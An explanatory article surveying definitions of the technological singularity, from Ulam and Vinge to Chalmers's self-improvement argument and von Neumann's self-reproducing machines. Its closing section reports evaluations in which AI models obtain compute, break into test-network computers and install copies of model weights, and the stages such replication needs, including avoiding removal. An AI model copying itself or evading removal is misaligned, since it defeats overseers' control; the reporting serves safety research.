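# What counts as a technological singularity, and whether it requires a post-scarcity society

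## The main meanings of "technological singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop working. The idea dates from the 1950s. Writers have since used the term for the arrival of minds smarter than any human, a steep acceleration of technical progress, a point beyond which forecasting fails, and a particular calendar year. Most people who use the term combine several of these meanings, but a person can accept one and reject another. When several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, whether they were right depended heavily on which meaning they intended.

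### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, a Hungarian-American who helped to found computing and had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". On this earliest definition, which does not involve thinking machines, a singularity is a point in history after which human affairs cannot continue in the form people know. Later writers often print the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann, as the futurist group Transpolitica does in *What is the Singularity?*, but it is Ulam's summary of one conversation, and he does not record which of them chose the word.

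The idea that machines would surpass humans developed separately. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines until they far surpass humans. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff expressed a related idea in equations.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in a few fields, computer science among them. Training such a machine would cost a great deal, but training the next one would cost very little, because owners could transfer the contents of memory from one machine to another. The copies would then join the human computer scientists in making computers cheaper. His model has two parts:

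- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, with a starting value of 1. R is the yearly spending on AI computers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The constant A, about 0.173, makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. For any positive level of spending, the squared term makes c reach infinity at a finite date, which is Solomonoff's "infinity point". He estimated that it was about 11 years away with a budget of ten million dollars a year, at a time when a full artificial community would cost a hundred million. With ten times that budget the estimate was 4.62 years, and with a tenth of it, 21.51 years.

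He did not believe the growth would become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years instead. He was most worried by the assumption that the price of computation would keep falling forever. Each past stage of the fall had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

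Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer, made the word popular. In a 1983 essay for *Omni* magazine, quoted by Transpolitica, he wrote that history will reach a singularity when humans create intelligences greater than their own and the world passes beyond their understanding. He called the transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as the change that follows when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

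Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

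Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might still produce no human insight after a thousand years of dog life. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a higher quality of thought, and Vinge based his best guesses about the world after the singularity on the strong kind.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. When answering questions about the book, he defined it slightly differently, as the point where progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, and he dated it to 2045. He estimated that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be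 a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

According to a reconstruction by the research group AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date rests largely on a guess at how much machine computation it takes to disrupt society and on the falling price of hardware, with a thousand dollars buying about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. Kurzweil kept to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of that book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That is fair, because he has used the term for a period, a threshold of human comprehension and a year.

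### Three schools that disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known attempt to classify these meanings. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change. People expect about as much change as they have already experienced, so they expect too little. The strong version claims that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

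Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable. The argument comes from chess. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. In the same way, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart as it is.

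The intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, focuses on a feedback loop between intelligence and technology. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can raise intelligence, smarter minds will use their gains to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

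The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that such a forecast is impossible. The intelligence-explosion school rejects its assumption that progress will keep its old pace after minds that run at the speed of transistors take it over. These two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky's page does not spell this out, because the claim that improvement will race ahead to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear.

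Absolute unpredictability seems the hardest of the strong claims to defend. One contributor to the online debate in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* turned Vinge's favourite analogy against him. Animals understand very little of human life, yet they predict the parts that matter to them well enough to survive. Humans might likewise draw simple conclusions about minds far above their own. Transpolitica gives the example of a nuclear bomb with a random trigger, where nobody can predict the timing but the result will clearly be terrible. Neither objection refutes a milder version of Vinge's thesis, that detailed forecasts fail.

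### Nine meanings in one survey

The three schools do not cover every meaning of the term. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings from the literature with some of their proponents.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
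| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new and better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
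| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance from human to posthuman intelligence | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

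Some of these meanings are close to opposites. On the inflexion-point meaning, the singularity is when progress is fastest and starts to slow, and it may already have happened. Sandberg cites an attempt by D. J. LePoire to fit such a curve to the history of physics, which puts the midpoint at 1925. The phase-transition meaning can yield several past singularities, since the economist Robin Hanson's long-run data show abrupt shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion-point meaning as only a label for a point on a curve, because he thought a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion.

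Sandberg agreed that the nine fall mainly into the same three groups, but he found further ambiguities within each. A singularity may be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. It may unfold on the timescale of computers or of history. Writers also use the term for different things: the moment itself, the process leading through it, or the long trend behind both.

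### What the definitions disagree about

The nine labels cover a few different kinds of claim. In 1993, Vinge defined the singularity by its cause, superhuman minds. In 2005, Kurzweil defined it by the rate of change and its effect on human life. Vinge's 1983 essay emphasizes a limit to prediction. Solomonoff's infinity point and Kurzweil's 2045 are events with dates.

An event can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A superhuman mind that its builders kept isolated, or that worked too slowly to change much, would not bring about rapid change. Human researchers with excellent but unintelligent tools might bring about rapid change without such a mind, and if that change transformed ordinary life thoroughly enough, it would fit both Ulam's description and Kurzweil's. A limit on prediction depends partly on who is predicting, because the same event can baffle one forecaster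 and only mildly surprise another. Dates are the easiest of these criteria to check, although they explain the least.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge himself calls two things "the essence of the Singularity": superhumanity and, a few pages later, the "intellectual runaway". He presumably saw no conflict, since he expected superhuman minds to set off the runaway. But the two phrases describe different events for anyone who doubts that link.

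The relevant evidence also depends on which meaning is chosen. Long-run data on population, output or invention are relevant to the claim that change is accelerating, but Sandberg concluded that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

### Borrowings from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, often because it goes to infinity there. For example, the function 1/(t₀ − t) grows without limit as the time t, measured in years, approaches the date t₀. It equals 0.1 ten years before that date, 1 a year before, and about 365 a day before. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every two years, becomes enormous but has a finite value on every date. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post on the science blog Soft Machines, points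 out that the exponential curve at the centre of Kurzweil's argument therefore contains no singularity.

Kurzweil has nonetheless relied on the mathematical sense. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* he speculates that a future civilisation able to colonise other universes could exceed any specific finite level of intelligence, and he says that this is exactly what happens at a singularity in a mathematical function. The comparison is not quite right, because growth towards a singularity must exceed every finite level by a fixed date. An exponential curve or an upward-sloping straight line also exceeds every finite level if it has unlimited time, but neither has a singularity.

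A year later, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained the word through physics, telling critics to picture the event horizon of a black hole instead of infinity. But physicists use "singularity" for the place inside a black hole where their equations give infinite density. The event horizon is the boundary around it, from behind which no light escapes. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose essay Kurzweil was answering, made the same substitution in The Technium, calling the point of no return the singularity. Kurzweil also said that matter at the horizon is dense enough to make it hard to see past, which is wrong too, since a sufficiently large black hole has a lower average density than water. More practically, the metaphor is misleading because a black hole's horizon stays put as a distant observer approaches, whereas people's view of the future moves forward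 with them, so a decade that looks opaque now may look ordinary as it gets closer.

Sandberg thinks some readers are wrong to dismiss the idea as unphysical because they assume the word "singularity" must imply an infinite quantity. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which physicists take to mark the limits of those theories. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that something outside the model will take over before the predicted date. Solomonoff interpreted his own equations this way.

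### Related terms

The confusion extends to the related term "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, and contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI, mostly mean an intelligence explosion when they write about the singularity. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, AI safety researchers have largely stopped using the word "singularity".

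| Term | Meaning | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| Technological singularity | Technology advances so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop working | A period in history |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines able to design better machines do so repeatedly, until they far surpass humans | A process, and one possible cause of a singularity |
| Hard takeoff | The transition to superintelligence happens quickly and suddenly | A speed |
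| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | A kind of mind |

Some researchers separate an intelligence explosion from a hard takeoff. AISafety.info cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that human engineers may produce large leaps in AI through ordinary improvements before any machine starts improving itself, which would make a hard takeoff possible without an intelligence explosion.

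### Self-improving or self-replicating AI as a definition

A popular short definition of the technological singularity is the creation of rapidly self-improving or self-replicating AI. It is narrower than Vinge's definition in one respect, because it includes only AI. Vinge's singularity could also be brought about by a society of people with surgically or genetically enhanced minds, or by a computer network that became superhuman only in combination with its human users.

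The popular definition is much wider in another respect, because it sets no level of intelligence, whereas Vinge requires a mind beyond the human level. A program that quickly improved itself from poor to mediocre would qualify, and so would one that copied itself across thousands of machines without getting any better. The popular definition also places the singularity at the moment such a program is created, which several older accounts put well before the singularity. Solomonoff treated a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as an early milestone, more than twenty years before the infinity point by his estimates. Kurzweil likewise expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles before the singularity, which arrives only when unenhanced people can no longer keep up.

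Self-improvement is a much more established part of the definition than self-replication. It appears throughout the literature from Good onward, and two of Sandberg's nine meanings are based on it, while none is based on self-replication. Copying does appear in the growth models, where it explains how a research workforce could expand so quickly. Solomonoff counted on ten thousand duplicates of his first machine, and Sandberg expects extremely rapid growth if mental capital can be copied. Both treat copying as a way to speed up progress, not as the singularity itself.

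The popular definition also leaves out who would receive the goods that fast progress would yield, and so does every other definition from Ulam's to Kurzweil's, including Sandberg's nine. Sandberg's entry on accelerating change includes economic growth, but growth concerns how much an economy produces rather than who receives it. Solomonoff lists food and shelter for billions of people among the large projects that intelligent machines might help to run, but as an application, not as part of his infinity point. Vinge comes closest, but he brings in abundance only as a contrast. He wrote that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not count as a singularity.

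## Self-improvement as the defining feature

The self-improving half of the popular definition goes back to I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959) ended an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, by predicting that people could put a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His definition of learning in the same lecture is still useful. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching that aim. If it also improves its method of making such improvements, Good called this learning of type II. Only in type II learning do improvements make further improvement easier. For example, a program that gets better at chess with practice is learning in the ordinary way, while one that gets better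 at learning chess is doing type II learning.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined how the loop might start. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

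### Good's argument

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most of them date to 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
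4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result is an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote only that the machine could design "even better machines", without spelling out that the process would repeat. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning. He argued that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each machine in the sequence.

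This reasoning assumes that a better design exists and that a good enough designer can find it. It also assumes that "better" means "better at designing machines". By Good's definition, the original machine surpasses humans at everything, including design, but the definition doesn't specify how the next machine compares with its maker. A successor that was better at physics and medicine but no better at designing machines would end the sequence.

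A smaller problem is the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Much of it is, but designers also need materials, factories and test results. A machine that surpassed everyone at the intellectual part could still have to wait for these.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to make the argument precise enough that anyone who rejected it would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

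1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

If all three premises hold, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Each premise assumes that there is no "defeater", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. If the systems lack that capacity altogether, the argument itself fails.

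Chalmers argued that AI will arrive because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and because people will probably be able to simulate a brain eventually. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", his term for a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way to make a human-level intelligence, is not extendible in any obvious way, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

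Chalmers uses Good's loop to argue for the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose AI₁ is the first system above the human level, and δ is the difference in intelligence between it and its creator. If each system creates a successor that is better than itself by at least δ, enough steps will add up to superintelligence. To justify the premise that each system does this, Chalmers needs to assume that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis.

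Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion can depend on this thesis. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence explodes only in the first.

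The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in a symposium on the paper. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions already set a minimum size for each step. That is correct, but one can still doubt whether each system can manage a step of that size. Chalmers accepted that the thesis was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 contributions had focused on it.

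Chalmers also showed that the argument needs only some ability that grows along with the power to create systems that have more of it, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming might be one such ability. Other abilities would explode only if they rose with it. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he left open how many abilities would rise this way.

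### Where the loop could fail

At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher offered him a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggested that it fails because a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain probably limits what any teaching can achieve.

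A defender of Good can reply that AI designers can change the architecture, add hardware or start again with a different method, instead of having to work with the brain they are given. This difference removes one cause of diminishing returns, though there may be others.

Chalmers defends proportionality by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. He wrote that Turing was not so very different from an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". However, Turing's computers could not design anything better than themselves, so the example is weak evidence that a designer's extra ability passes to the next designer.

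Greater intelligence may not overcome some obstacles. An editor's note printed with Good's 1962 essay warned that certain scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article on recursive self-improvement (RSI), reports a more practical objection from the entrepreneur Matthew Barnett, who sees "data and compute bottlenecks". A cleverer system might find ways to use less of both, but it might still have to wait months for an experiment to finish. Chalmers granted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

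Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as one about returns, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, that slowly only because a few of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

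For AI, Yudkowsky described three cases:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that a system which puts in an amount of work w gets back only log(w) in improvement and then reinvests it. Starting from 1,000 units of work, with natural logarithms, the return is 6.908. Reinvestment raises it to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system pulls far ahead.
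- With k well above 1, a system that can quickly rewrite its software or acquire more hardware improves explosively, without first having to build chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the explosive case, mainly because an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. Farming, science and computing all produced gains that led to further gains, but people could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He also returned to Moore's law, arguing that if chip engineers were programs that ran faster on each new chip, progress should speed up, unless chips happened to become much harder to improve just when AI took over the work.

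This is a good reason not to treat the past rate of progress as a ceiling. It does not show that k is well above 1, and Yudkowsky himself listed evidence against this. In chess, exponentially more computing power produces only a steady rise in a program's rating. He also suspected that many sciences need exponentially more investment to keep progressing at a roughly constant rate. As he said, the size of the returns is an open problem.

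Even a machine that could design its superior might choose not to. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself", and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Salib (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, that AI will not want to improve itself, and concludes that people should lower their estimates of existential risk from AI. Yudkowsky set motives aside to study the returns on self-improvement, but he expected almost any goal to give a machine a reason to become smarter, because intelligence would help it achieve that goal. Whether a machine would choose to improve itself depends largely on whether it would regard the improved version as itself or as a rival.

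### What counts as the "self"

I. J. Good thought that what counts as self-improvement was partly a choice of words. He wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The choice matters more now, because people use "self-improvement" for very different arrangements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes systems that revise their own answers, adapt the software around them while in use, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. A system that revises an answer may be no better at the next one, whereas AI research can change what every later system can do.

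| What counts as the "self" | How it improves | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One program | It edits its own code | Goals, tests, hardware |
| A model and its successors | The model designs and trains the next one | Goals, hardware, much of the data |
| A laboratory | Staff and models together build better models | Chips, electricity, money |
| The whole industry | Laboratories, chip makers and suppliers improve one another's products | Raw materials, customers |

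Yudkowsky preferred a broad definition of self-improvement. On his definition, an AI, or a population of AIs, improves itself if it rewrites its code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more computers, all of which add to the system's problem-solving ability. If a program works on its own code for a week and can then invent powerful new technologies, he thought any definition under which it has not improved itself is wrong.

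Economists also use the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models how AI may speed up AI research and development, according to a research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That description does not require a machine to work alone.

A broad enough definition of self-improvement includes things that nobody would call a singularity. By 2013 the largest computer chips had more than two billion transistors, and engineers could no longer design them without software that ran on earlier chips. If the "self" includes the people who work in the computer industry, then the industry has been improving itself for decades.

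Dean Ball proposed separating the ordinary cases from the new one by distinguishing weak from strong recursion. He works at OpenAI but made the proposal in November 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he speaks only for himself. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball thinks this has never happened, even among humans, because each generation leaves more knowledge to the next but parents do not design better brains for their children.

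Ball was responding to an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's AI models were improving faster on well-specified tasks. He asked who specified the tasks. If researchers set the tasks and managers set the objectives, the recursion is weak, and he saw almost no evidence of strong recursion. His employer has a stake in this question, and he uses the distinction to argue against a ban on using AI to improve AI. The distinction is sound, but it leaves a wide gap between a tool that only helps and a machine that does everything.

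Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical and asks what the "self" is. His answer starts from a line in Chen and colleagues' paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A program that writes code can run it to check whether it works, but it has no comparable signal for whether a research question is worthwhile or a failing approach should be abandoned. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark therefore need not carry over to the rest of the work of building a better AI.

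Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only a howl. Many AI agents are copies with the same training, so they may keep returning to the same ideas unless something outside supplies variety. The comparison fits a program that receives only its own output, but it fits less well for a laboratory where models run experiments and get results they did not produce themselves. Salvaggio's point about judgment is stronger because it also applies to the laboratory, as long as people there have to decide which results matter.

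### Some hard cases

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and many compilers can translate their own code. Suppose programmers add a technique to one of these compilers that makes the programs it compiles faster. The old version compiles the new one, which then compiles itself and becomes faster too. If it compiles itself again, it normally produces the same compiler. The program has improved itself in a literal sense, but it got faster only once, and the idea came from the programmers.

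Iron tools are an even weaker case. They made smiths more productive, and better iron made better tools, so there was a real feedback loop, which lasted for centuries. But the smiths designed the improvements, so this counts as self-improvement only if the "self" includes them.

A model might plan and train a better successor without help, only for the successor to fail to do the same. For one generation this would meet Ball's definition of strong recursion, and many people would call the model a self-improving AI. There would be no intelligence explosion, because the step would not repeat. The successor could still change the world. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He argues that speed and numbers alone might bring a system very close to superintelligence, even if its algorithms could get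 no better.

Present practice is closest to a laboratory where AI does the work and people choose the goals, which is weak recursion by Ball's test. In Good's 1962 scenario, people similarly ask the machine for a better design, and he wanted the United Nations to control the eventual system. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could therefore happen while people still set the goals, as long as each machine was a better designer than the last. Ball expects that weak recursion could soon make AI improve faster than it ever has.

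Human decisions might slow such a laboratory down without stopping it. If they take up a tenth of each development cycle at first and never get quicker, even infinitely fast machines could make the cycle at most ten times as fast. It seems better to define the singularity by whether the AI does the design work and whether its successor does that work better. Whether people remain in charge is at least as important, but that is a separate question about control.

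### The process or its result

Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. In what he called the core sense, which lies between these, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism. On this view, recursive self-improvement is essential. In his 2012 reply, he added that a singularity is a rapid rise to superintelligence, and that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity".

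Yudkowsky also defines an intelligence explosion by the process of self-improvement, and he distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up. He gives the example of Robin Hanson's model, in which simulated human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles every few months. That would be an astonishing change, but not an intelligence explosion, because nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest human.

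Vinge's 1993 definition requires only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any route. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition falls between Vinge's and those based on self-improvement. They describe a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems whose abilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole", but they do not require each machine to design the next.

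In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad says a singularity hypothesis has three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The version he examines is about the general intelligence of artificial agents that recursively improve themselves. He rejects it because he finds its growth assumptions implausible.

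These definitions differ even on simple cases. If human engineers built a superintelligence with no help from earlier AI, that would be a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Chalmers's. If an AI redesigned itself several times and then stopped a little above the human level, self-improvement would have occurred without leading to superintelligence. Vinge's definition would probably include this case too, but Chalmers's would not.

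If the definition of a singularity requires self-improvement to produce superintelligence, an early improvement may not show whether a singularity has begun. A series of improvements that will compound into superintelligence and one that will soon stop can both start with the same gain of 10%.

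## Self-replication and how it differs from self-improvement

Self-improvement makes a machine better at something, while self-replication only makes more machines. Either one satisfies the popular definition. Whether copying alone could plausibly bring about a singularity depends on what the copies can do.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

John von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam brought the word "singularity" into the subject, was also the first to work out in detail how a machine could build a copy of itself. He lectured on the problem in the late 1940s. After von Neumann's death, his editor, Arthur Burks, completed his book on it, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966).

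Many people thought a machine could not copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists some of their reasons. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves: an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another was that copying would lead to an infinite regress. The machine would need a description of itself, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on.

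Von Neumann's machine has four parts and sits among a plentiful supply of components:

1. The constructor builds any machine for which it has instructions.
2. The copier duplicates any set of instructions without carrying them out.
3. The controller makes the constructor build a new machine, makes the copier duplicate the instructions, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.
4. The instructions describe the constructor, the copier and the controller.

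The instructions do not need to describe themselves, because the copier gives the new machine its own set, and this prevents an infinite regress. The original machine both follows the instructions and copies them. Living cells do much the same with DNA, though von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew DNA's structure.

The design also allows for change. Suppose the instructions describe an extra device, such as a drill, as well as the three working parts. If a copying error alters the description of the drill, the next machine will have a different drill and will pass it on. Most altered drills would be worse, but selection could favour the few that were better. Von Neumann's machine can therefore evolve through accidental changes, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine designs its successor. Freitas and Gilbreath note that von Neumann left the question of whether a line of such machines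 could become steadily better "largely untouched".

Replication is only impressive if the machine builds most of the copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Copying a computer file is closer to this case than to von Neumann's self-replicating machine, because the computer already supplies everything except the information.

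People use "self-replication" to mean at least three things: a program that copies its files to another computer, an AI workforce that grows because its owners run more copies, and factories or robots that build more factories and robots. Each kind of copying has different limits.

### Programs that copy their files

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To replicate over the internet without help, it would have to obtain its weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start working there and avoid removal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests simplified versions of these skills. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 replication tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

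These figures measure component skills, not complete replication. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time, unless it could retry. AISI explains that failing the component tests is good evidence that a model cannot replicate, but passing them all would not prove that it can. The institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

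Other researchers have tested self-replication from start to finish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims that existing systems had crossed the "self-replication red line". In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had models break into computers on a test network and install working copies of themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

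The 81% comes from tests in which the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI spreading by itself.

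The closed models in Palisade's tests, which run on their owners' servers, copied the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, instead of their own. By von Neumann's standard, that is construction but not self-reproduction, because the offspring differs from the parent. The copying could continue from there only if Qwen could do it too.

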